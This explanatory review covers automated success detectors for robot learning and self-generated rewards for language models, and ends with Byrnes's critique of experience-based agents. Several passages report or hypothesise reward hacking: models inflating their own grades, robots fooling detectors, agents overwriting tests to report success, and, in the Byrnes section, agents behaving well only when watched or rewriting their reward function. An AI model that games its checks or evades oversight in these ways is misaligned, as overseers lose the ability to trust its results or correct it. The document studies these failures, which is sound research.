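The constant $T$ controls how extreme the probabilities are. Chen set it to 0.9 so that the probabilities matched the outcomes on validation data. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability is 0.90, compared with 0.88 without the adjustment.

The detector learned from 52,598 recorded attempts. Other AI models labeled 10,216 of them. A label was accepted only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were both at least 90% confident in it and Claude Opus 5.5 did not veto it. Chen warns that this does not remove errors the models share. Chen also created examples of failure by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Some of these failure labels are probably wrong, because a shortened recording can still show a success if the instruction asked for little.

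Judging an attempt takes a quarter of a second, and the computing costs about $0.19 per thousand attempts. The software can already turn the verdict into a reward, but Chen has not tested how robots learn from that reward. Chen warns that a controller may exploit errors in the verdicts or end an attempt too early.

### What people still labelled for Physical Intelligence

*A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines human and learned evaluation to train robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and a learned value function scores the steps within it.

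In simplified form, every time step costs 1, a success stops the costs, and a failure adds a large penalty. From the labelled attempts, the value function $V$ learns to predict the return from any image. For an attempt that is going well, this is roughly minus the number of steps left. A stretch of $N$ steps then receives the score

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 200 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The score is $-50 - 120 + 200 = 30$, so this stretch saved 30 steps compared with the first prediction. The policy learns from both good and bad stretches, each labeled as such, and the robot then runs the policy with the label set to "good".

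On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots judged every step internally, but those judgements were based on one human verdict per attempt. People also corrected the robots by remote control and reset the scenes. Human annotators judged the final results, so the measured improvement does not depend on the value function's own estimates.

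### How often vision-language models are wrong

*FailBench* is the broadest test so far of whether a vision-language model can give a single verdict on each attempt, as Physical Intelligence's staff did. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on failures that researchers had staged or edited into a recording.

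The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises. Subtracting this from 100% gives a balanced error rate, which is 50% for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an error rate of 23%. On contact-rich assembly, such as fitting parts into a task board, no model had an error rate below 40%. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when the outcome depended on whether two objects were touching.

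*FailBench* did not include the newest models, but Chen tested several of them while evaluating RoboJev. The table converts these results to balanced error rates:

| Judge | Attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm | Attempts from unseen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 4.8% | 21.8% |
| The same model before training on robot data | 11.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.2% | 20.9% |
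| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.1% | 26.1% |
| Robometer | 32.3% | 40.2% |

Training helped RoboJev judge attempts by the SO-101, whose other attempts were in its training data, but made no clear difference in unseen laboratories. The comparison is not quite fair to the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which received only four images per attempt. Even so, a judge that is wrong 5% to 8% of the time on one robot may be wrong more than 20% of the time elsewhere.

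Navasardyan and colleagues found that all five detectors trained specifically for robot failures did worse than the general models they came from, though two of the differences were negligible. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but always answering "failure" would have scored 79.7% on the same test, because that share of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

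A general model may instead be too quick to declare success. Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of Gemma 4, a model from Google, and found that it often mentioned a doubtful detail and then declared success anyway. Its verdict on one failed stacking attempt ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." When the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the model reported that the apple was clearly visible inside. Longer reasoning did not help, since wrong answers came with more of it than right ones. This inspection covered a small share of one model's errors, so it does not show that every judge is too generous. RoboJev, for example, often underestimated the probability of success in unseen laboratories.

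Better images help a little. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate fell from 22.7% to 20.3% when it first chose the relevant part of the scene and then judged a close-up of it. The close-ups corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Some videos are too unclear even for a person to judge, including 65 of the 200 from public collections that Chen had a person label.

Other tests use a graded scale instead of a yes-or-no judgment. *RoboReward* (2026) has models rate attempts from 1 to 5 and compares their ratings with reference scores. The best model, trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average, and GPT-5 mini by 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to an attempt to open a drawer that left it closed and a 2 to an attempt that opened it.

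*TOPReward* (2026) reports a much better result. Its method uses the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to possible answers, without any training on robot data. Given one random success and one random failure, it scored the success higher 96.5% of the time. However, the test contained only 279 attempts and seems to have been easy, because Robometer scored 93.0% on it but only 77.7% on Chen's attempts by the SO-101. Robot performance also improved only modestly. When an arm learned to put a toy car in a box, weighting its examples by this reward gave a score of 3 out of 10, compared with 2 for plain imitation.

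A judge with an error rate of 23% can still be useful if its mistakes are random. According to Rad and colleagues' formula, learning goes in the right direction as long as the judge accepts a larger share of successes than of failures. This judge would accept about 77% of successes and 23% of failures. However, it would understate progress. If a robot's true success rate rose from 40% to 81%, the measured rate would rise only from 45% to 67%. Mistakes that the robot can cause would instead overstate progress, because the measured rate can then rise while the true rate stays the same.

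### Three systems from 2026

Three recent systems reduce the human share of the work in different ways. *Learning from Failure*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), presents Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), in which a person says whether an attempt failed and the robot works out what it should have done instead. (RoboJev is by a different Chen.) In *ENPIRE*, by Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), AI coding agents write the success detector and then run the experiments. In FIND, by Fang and colleagues, a vision-language model compares photographs taken before and after each attempt.

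| | DGAC | ENPIRE | FIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 81%, up from 40% | 99% within eight tries | 71.9%, up from 55% |
| Who specified success | Researchers, with a written criterion for each task | Researchers, with a task description and labelled examples | Researchers, with eight written instructions |
| What sensed it in training | People watching the robot | Cameras, arm position and force readings | One camera view, before and after |
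| How often the judge was wrong | No figure for the people | No figure | 0 of 100 in a test before training |
| Who measured the final result | Not named | The automatic detector | People |

### DGAC: learning what should have happened

A failed attempt shows the robot what not to do, but it does not show what would have worked. DGAC fills this gap with three models that Chen and colleagues first trained on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. The policy proposes movements. The dynamics model predicts what the scene will look like after a movement. The value model estimates how close a scene is to success. Its training target is

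$$V_t = \gamma^{T-t}\, r_T$$

where $T$ is the last step of the attempt and $r_T$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a scene 50 steps before a success is worth 0.61, and one 50 steps before a failure is worth −0.61.

The robot corrects a moment from a failed attempt as follows:

1. It looks through its successful attempts for a moment with a similar value and a similar scene. If there is none, it skips the correction.
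2. It generates several possible movements, partly guided by what it did in the successful attempt.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each movement, and the value model scores the results.
4. The movement with the highest score replaces the original one in the training data.

For each task, the robot started from 25 demonstrations and went through two rounds of 20 attempts. A mobile robot called Stretch improved its average success rate on five tasks, such as putting socks in a drawer and closing it, from 41.3% to 76.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the second. A Franka arm improved its average on two more tasks from 36.7% to 70.0%. Across all seven tasks, the average rose from 40% to 81%.

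People reset every scene and labelled all 40 outcomes for each task. The project page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, describes the gain as achieved "without human intervention", but that is true only of the corrections. Chen and colleagues say in the paper that the method relies on human labels and list reliable automatic scoring as future work.

The robot's internal judgement therefore ranks movements and does not decide whether the task was done. To test the ranking, the researchers put the robot back into 30 failed situations and had it carry out the best-ranked, middle-ranked and worst-ranked of the proposed movements. It went on to succeed 19 times with the best, 10 with the middle and once with the worst. The ranking is clearly informative, but more than a third of its first choices did not rescue the attempt.

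Poorly chosen corrections can make a robot perform worse than no corrections. On the same recorded attempts, the Stretch robot reached 62.7% without corrections but only 52.0% with corrections picked at random from the proposals. It reached 64.0% when a general vision-language model picked the corrections, and 85.3% when the robot's own models did.

The robot also sometimes failed to notice that a task had become impossible. Of 37 failed attempts that people had sorted by hand, eight had changed the scene so much that the task could no longer be completed. The robot still accepted corrections for 18% of the moments in those eight attempts. These corrections made up about 7% of the total, so they probably did little damage.

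Dynamics models, like success detectors, can be too optimistic because they were trained on too few failures. *VLAW* tested this on 20 real failures and 30 real successes. A model that had learned robot tasks only from expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the failures and missed two of the successes. After further training on the robot's own attempts, it predicted success in only one of the failures but missed four of the successes. Chen and colleagues also let their robots practise on their own before the main training. Skipping this stage lowered the final success rate on the Stretch robot from 85.3% to 65.3%.

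The final figures come from 15 trials per task, so one trial changes a task's score by almost 7 points. The average over all seven tasks is more reliable, and a 41-point difference is far too large to be chance. The paper defines success for each task, for instance that both socks are in the drawer and the drawer is fully closed, but does not identify who scored these trials. People labelled the training attempts, so there was no automatic detector for the robot to learn to fool.

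### ENPIRE: agents that write the judge

ENPIRE reduces human involvement much further, in two stages. In the first, people describe a task and provide a few minutes of labelled successes and failures. They also set targets for the success detector's speed, its precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and its recall (the share of real successes that it reports). A coding agent then writes programs that score each attempt and reset the scene, and refines them against the labelled examples. In the second stage, agents try different ways of training the robot and keep whatever raises the success rate.

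One task was to push the strap of a zip tie through its head. The agent's detector found the head and the strap in images from two cameras and checked in each image whether enough of the strap had passed through. It combined the two results because a strap behind the head can look inserted from one side. To check whether a pin was inserted in a hole, another agent combined the pin's alignment in the image with its depth and the force on the gripper. Including force is sensible given the results of *FailBench*, since force readings provide information about contact that images often lack.

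Xiao and colleagues also guarded against cheating. While an agent was writing the zip-tie detector, it could study its mistakes on the test examples but could not train on them or change how the program calculated its score. Once the detector was finished, the agents that trained the robot could use it but not edit it, so they could not redefine success. They could still come across a policy that the detector misjudged.

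The agents reached high success rates quickly. In pin insertion, their goal was 50 successes in a row. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding in 50 given attempts in a row, so the goal is demanding if the detector is right. One agent with one robot needed more than an hour and a half to get close to perfect, while eight agents with eight robots needed about 40 minutes. Real hardware was harder than simulation. All three coding agents compared could push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed with the real robot.

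The headline figure of 99% needs two qualifications. First, it counts a trial as a success if the robot completes the task within eight tries, which the *ENPIRE* project page writes as "99% pass@8". If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that the tries are not independent, because the robot can respond to its last failure. They argue that a reliable robot needs to be able to recover from mistakes. That is reasonable for a task such as inserting a pin, which the robot can simply try again, but less so for a task in which a failed attempt breaks something.

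The more important qualification is that the automatic detector that supplied the reward in training also scores each trial, "without human judgment", according to the project page. Xiao and colleagues report neither an error rate for the finished detectors nor a separate count by people. The 99% is therefore the rate at which the robots satisfied the detector, which could be high because they did the task well or because they learned to exploit a flaw in the detector.

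Repeated tries make this worse, because each one gives the detector another chance to be wrong. If it accepted 5% of failures, independently each time, a robot that never succeeded would pass 34% of its trials. An error of this size could not by itself produce a rate of 99%, but a flaw that the robot can trigger reliably could. The videos on the project page make it very unlikely that the robots simply fail, but how far the true success rate is below the reported one remains unknown. A person could measure the difference by watching a few hundred recorded trials.

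### FIND: practising whatever the table allows

FIND needs neither a reset program nor a person to score its attempts in training. Its arm works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer, so the end of one attempt is usually a possible start for another. Each cycle runs like this:

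1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and determines which tasks are possible.
2. A program picks one of them, favouring those that the robot has recently done badly.
3. The robot attempts the task, and a camera takes one picture before and one after.
4. The vision-language model compares the pictures with the instruction and answers 1 or 0. The answer becomes the reward and updates the robot's record for that task.

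If $\hat{p}_i$ is the robot's success rate in its last 20 attempts at task $i$, the program gives the task a weight of

$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\ 1 - \hat{p}_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small minimum, and picks each possible task in proportion to its weight. With three possible tasks and success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, the chances are about 7%, 36% and 57%.

In this design, a false positive rewards a failure and also makes the robot seem better at the task than it is, so the robot practises that task less. If the judge accepted half of the failures at the hardest of these three tasks, the recorded success rate would be 60% instead of 20%, and the chance of practising that task would fall from 57% to 40%.

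Before training, Fang and colleagues tested the judge on 100 pairs of pictures that people had labelled, and it got all of them right. Four other models scored between 95% and 98%. With only 100 pairs, the judge's true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below the 23% in *FailBench*. The camera and table never change in FIND, and most of its tasks end with an object in a visibly different place, an outcome that vision-language models judge well. A pair of pictures would not show whether the robot had knocked something over and put it back in between.

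The robot started with a VLA from Physical Intelligence that Fang and colleagues had trained further on 400 demonstrations, and it learned only small corrections to that model's movements. No one scored the practice attempts, but a person had to step in 30 times during the six-hour run to rearrange the objects, most often because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

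For the final test, people scored 20 separate trials of each task in each of five training runs, 800 in all. The success rate was 71.9%, compared with 55% at the start. The improvement is much smaller than DGAC's and the final rate is well below ENPIRE's, but the measurement does not depend on the judge that supplied the reward.

At the end of training, the judge counted 70.4% of practice attempts as successes, close to the 71.9% that people counted in the test trials. The two figures could agree partly by luck, if the judge's wrongly counted successes and failures cancelled out. But if the robot had learned to fool its judge, the judge's figure should have been well above 71.9%.

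## Language models rewarded by their own judgement or by measured results

A robot that judges its own work has a picture of the cable or the mug, but a language model has no sensor that could show it the right answer to a mathematics problem. If nobody supplies that answer, the model can compute a reward only from what it already contains.

Researchers have tried this because answer keys are expensive. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models match or surpass human experts.

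### Confidence, agreement and self-grading

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program can compute the model's confidence from these numbers. One measure is *self-certainty*:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. $U$ gives every token the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from $U$. The reward is zero if the model assigns all tokens equal probability at every step, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on a few tokens.

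A reward based on agreement can be computed from the model's answers alone. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

For a self-grade, a prompt asks the model to mark its own answer, and the mark becomes the reward.

He and colleagues call confidence and agreement "intrinsic" rewards, but both are internally generated rewards for the assigned task.

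### Why majority agreement can help or harm

Suppose that a model answers 12 to a problem 60% of the time and 15 the other 40%. Rewarding agreement makes 12 more common, whether or not it is right. He and colleagues derive how far training would go if it fully optimised this reward before taking a new vote. If $p$ is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

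The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, each round doubles the weight of the majority answer:

| Rounds | Average reward | Accuracy if 12 is right | Accuracy if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 92% | 8% |

An engineer who saw only the reward could not distinguish the two cases. (In Rad and colleagues' terms, a wrong majority accepts no correct answers, so $J$ is negative for that problem.) A real update moves the share only part of the way to 1, but He and colleagues prove that the share still converges to 1 if every update raises it and the majority answer never changes.

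Suppose there are ten such problems, each with a 60–40 split. If the majority answer is right on eight of them, training raises accuracy from 56% to 80%. If it is right on only four, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. Even the rise to 80% overstates the benefit of training, because sampling many answers to each problem and taking the most common one would have given the same accuracy beforehand.

### Early gains and later collapse

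He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, training with the agreement reward at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four settings for each of five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

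How the models got worse depended on the reward formula. One of the five rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others average the confidence over the answer. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so models trained on these rewards padded their answers with repetition. Models trained on the other two rewards, self-certainty and agreement, got worse more slowly.

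Other experiments found similar failures:

- *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) trained three models on self-certainty alone. All three improved at first. On two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on a mathematics test then fell to zero as self-certainty rose.
- In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), answers to programming problems shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps of training on certainty. In a comparison run without such a reward they stayed at about 5,300.
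- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tried agreement and self-certainty on several models. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable with agreement reward, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps of self-certainty.

The ten-problem example doesn't explain an accuracy of zero. If training on one problem didn't affect the others, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose majority answer was correct. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the problems affect one another because they share the network's parameters. Making an answer more likely on one problem can make it slightly more likely on others. If the vote on another problem is close, that answer may win and earn reward, which makes it more likely again. The process often ends with the model giving the same answer to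 every problem, which earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree.

In Ding's experiments with a small network, removing the direction of change shared by the problems prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The results of He et al. fit this account. Their model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but always collapsed when trained on 512 or more. They suggest using agreement reward on small sets, for example to adapt a model to the 40 problems it is about to answer.

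The starting model also affects how soon training under agreement reward collapses. The share of correct rewards fell to almost nothing by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 80% for a related Qwen model that already had training in reasoning. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues therefore use the timing of the collapse to test which model is worth training. The test needs no answer key and about a fifth of the computation.

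A model could instead get its reward from other models. In *Co-RL* (Li, 2026), several models that share no parameters reward one another. Training this way, without using correct answers, raised average scores on seven text benchmarks by 3.0% to 8.6% and made collapse less of a problem. Mixing model families and sizes helped, presumably because different models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

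### Wrong labels that raised scores

An experiment by He and colleagues casts doubt on whether the early gains show that a model's majority vote identifies the right answers. They picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and trained the model on them, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority. One or two of the majority votes were correct in a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model's scores on two sets of competition problems still went up.

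The reward identified almost no correct answers, so it can't have improved the model that way. Some of the gain may come from better formatting. Other research, cited by He and colleagues, attributes early gains to learning how to present an answer. They also think that becoming more decisive on one problem can carry over to others. When they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, on which the highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong, it began to answer two unrelated problems correctly. Training on a problem seldom corrected the model's answer to it. Of 25 problems trained on separately, the model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

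A higher test score after training on self-generated reward is weak evidence that the reward was accurate. Researchers would have to compare that score with the score after training on deliberately useless rewards.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) gives another reason wrong votes can do little harm. Each training step adds up the changes from many problems, and if the changes from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. On five models, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. Training on correct answers still gave better final results, and majority voting mainly made the model's single attempts more likely to match the majority answer it would already have given.

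This seems to conflict with Ding's account, in which votes on different problems reinforce each other. Both could be right if the errors share a small component that is hard to detect in one update but builds up over hundreds of updates.

### When a model marks its own work

A model that grades itself can raise its reward by giving higher grades, which is easier than improving its answers. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B inflated their own grades on three tasks without a matching rise in accuracy.

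Self-assessment worked much better on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 24 from 2, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that (5 + 7) × 2 is 24. He and colleagues had two Qwen models solve these puzzles and judge their own solutions as right or wrong, then used those judgements as the reward. Both models improved more than they did with a confidence reward. Around training step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the models started to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to over 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request to check the answer.

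He and colleagues class this as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine whether an answer is correct. But the reward came from the model's own judgement, which could be wrong. It helped that checking an answer was much easier than finding one.

### Sixty runs of a model that set its own reward

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, also removed the task. Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter chat model, answered 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, including questions about AI risk and its own welfare, and some were moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it wanted to give, without any criteria, and that number became the answer's reward. In half of the 60 runs, the follow-up told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, while in the other half it only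 asked for a grade.

The reply containing the number earned reward only for being valid, so training encouraged answers that drew high numbers but did not directly encourage the model to give high numbers. In one run, the model learned to put praise in the answer itself, with phrases such as "a full Band 10/10".

In the other runs, some models talked of bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the identities ranged from Llama-3, a rival model, to the Guardian Angel of China. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so the differences must have grown out of chance variation in the answers and grades, with no outside standard to bring the runs back together.

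The untrained model was also a poor judge. When asked to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies. Of those grades, 42 were a 9, and grades bunched at the top do little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Many of the trained models claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering, whereas the original always denied all three. Zhong warns that many of them had started answering yes to almost any question. The claims are therefore poor evidence about what the models are like inside. Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately, so we cannot tell from the runs which feature of the set-up caused the variety, or whether a larger model would behave the same way.

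### Checkers that have everything they need

Everything that makes a formal proof valid is in its text, whereas a parcel can look delivered when it isn't. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verifies every step, so it comes about as close as possible to a trainer that knows the true state. He et al. point out that such a checker doesn't get worse as the model improves, whereas a confidence reward changes along with the model.

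Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe how a proof checker helped AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, become the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with the checker.

Program tests are a little weaker than Lean's proof checks because they show only what a program does on the inputs someone chose to test, and it may fail on others. Lean is also limited, since it cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant to prove.

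A model also learns nothing from an accurate checker if it always fails or always succeeds, because common training methods compare several answers to the same question. *當題目沒有標準答案，RLVR 該如何評分？* ("How should RLVR score questions without a standard answer?"), a blog post by tingerwu (2026), describes a small training run in which only 7 of 400 attempts were correct answers to a question that the model also sometimes got wrong. The model solved 41 of 256 test problems before training, and its best trained version solved 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

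Summaries and stories have no automatic checker. Many different summaries of an article can be good, so a judge has to decide how good each one is. The judge can be a person, who is limited by seeing only part of what happened, or another language model, which has its own biases.

One proposal is to turn the task into a game with a known answer. In RLSVR, as tingerwu explains, several agents summarise a text, but one of them, the spy, receives a version with parts missing. The others try to identify the spy from the summaries. The program that sets up the game has a record of which agent is the spy, so it can score the guesses without judging any summary. The difficult part is designing a game that requires the skill people want. A summary full of minor details might be strong evidence that its writer had the whole text, but still be tiresome to read.

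### Rewards measured in the world

Silver and Sutton want to go well beyond mathematics. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's advice before anyone has tried it. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They propose *grounded rewards*, which are based on what happens after the agent acts. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a teaching assistant from exam results. Costs, error rates and energy consumption could also serve as signals. So can a person's report, if it describes a result, such as how a cake tasted, rather than a judgement made from reading the recipe.

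No single signal captures what a user wants, so they suggest a reward function that combines several. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output one number as the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the function might use heart rate, sleep and steps. Training would have two levels, with the agent learning to improve the measured signals and the user's feedback on their satisfaction being used to adjust which signals count over time.

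Suppose the reward is 0.5 times the number of steps in thousands plus 0.5 times the hours of sleep. If the assistant advises a long walk at night, the user takes 4,000 more steps but sleeps two hours less, so the reward rises by $2 - 1 = 1$. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The same advice now changes the reward by $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$, so the assistant learns to stop giving it.

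The proposal addresses a real weakness of self-generated reward. A majority vote among a model's own answers provides no outside check on them, whereas a measurement such as the user's heart rate does. But sensor readings can still be manipulated. A step counter would count just as many steps on the collar of the user's dog, and an agent that could arrange this could get reward without the user walking, much like the robot with a photograph over its lens could get reward without doing its task.

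Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, but they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can notice when its behaviour distresses people and change it, and people can correct a bad reward function step by step. In their example, an agent told to maximise paperclips would have its reward function modified long before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

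### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes studies what code to write to make a highly capable AI care about a particular thing. In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he agrees that agents may become extremely capable by learning from experience, but argues that this approach would not make them safe.

The reward function may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent earns points for passing program tests and can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Even a correct reward function may not be enough, because an agent that plans ahead evaluates its plans with a learned estimate of value, which can be wrong in new situations. Experience normally corrects the estimate after the agent acts, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function.

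Developers usually deal with such problems by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward or the training environment. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and then fail suddenly. An agent that is good enough at planning will plan around the developers' corrections, much as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It could behave well while anyone is watching. This challenges the step-by-step correction that Silver and Sutton rely on.

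Byrnes also doubts that noticing distress would make an agent kinder, because an agent can know that a user is unhappy without caring. Most people do care, which Byrnes attributes to social drives built into the human reward function. Today's language models learn much of their considerate behaviour from human writing. An agent that learned almost everything from reinforcement would have neither source, so Byrnes expects it to be callous by default.

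This prediction is less certain than the argument about correction because it depends on how much future agents still learn from human text. Whether or not it holds, Silver and Sutton do not explain what would make an agent want the user feedback that adjusts its reward function to be honest rather than favourable.

One reader objected to the post, suggesting that developers who want very capable systems will have to stop them from exploiting flawed rewards anyway, which would leave the developers with tools for alignment. Byrnes replied that developers can train away the lying and cheating they can observe in current models, but that the argument concerns future agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

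Another reader pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that only gave the feeling of having solved a famous problem, so some way of learning must produce minds that turn down false rewards. Byrnes agreed, and explained that the mathematician judges the plan to take the drug by current values, which the drug has not yet changed. The reader thought this was too fragile to rely on, because an agent that has learned to care about a button might start to care about the wire behind it once it understood slightly more.

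Byrnes does not claim to have a solution, but guesses that one exists, because some people, including some very clever and ambitious ones, have good values. Designers could try to copy whatever in the human reward function makes kindness feel good in itself. According to Byrnes, nobody yet knows how that part works.
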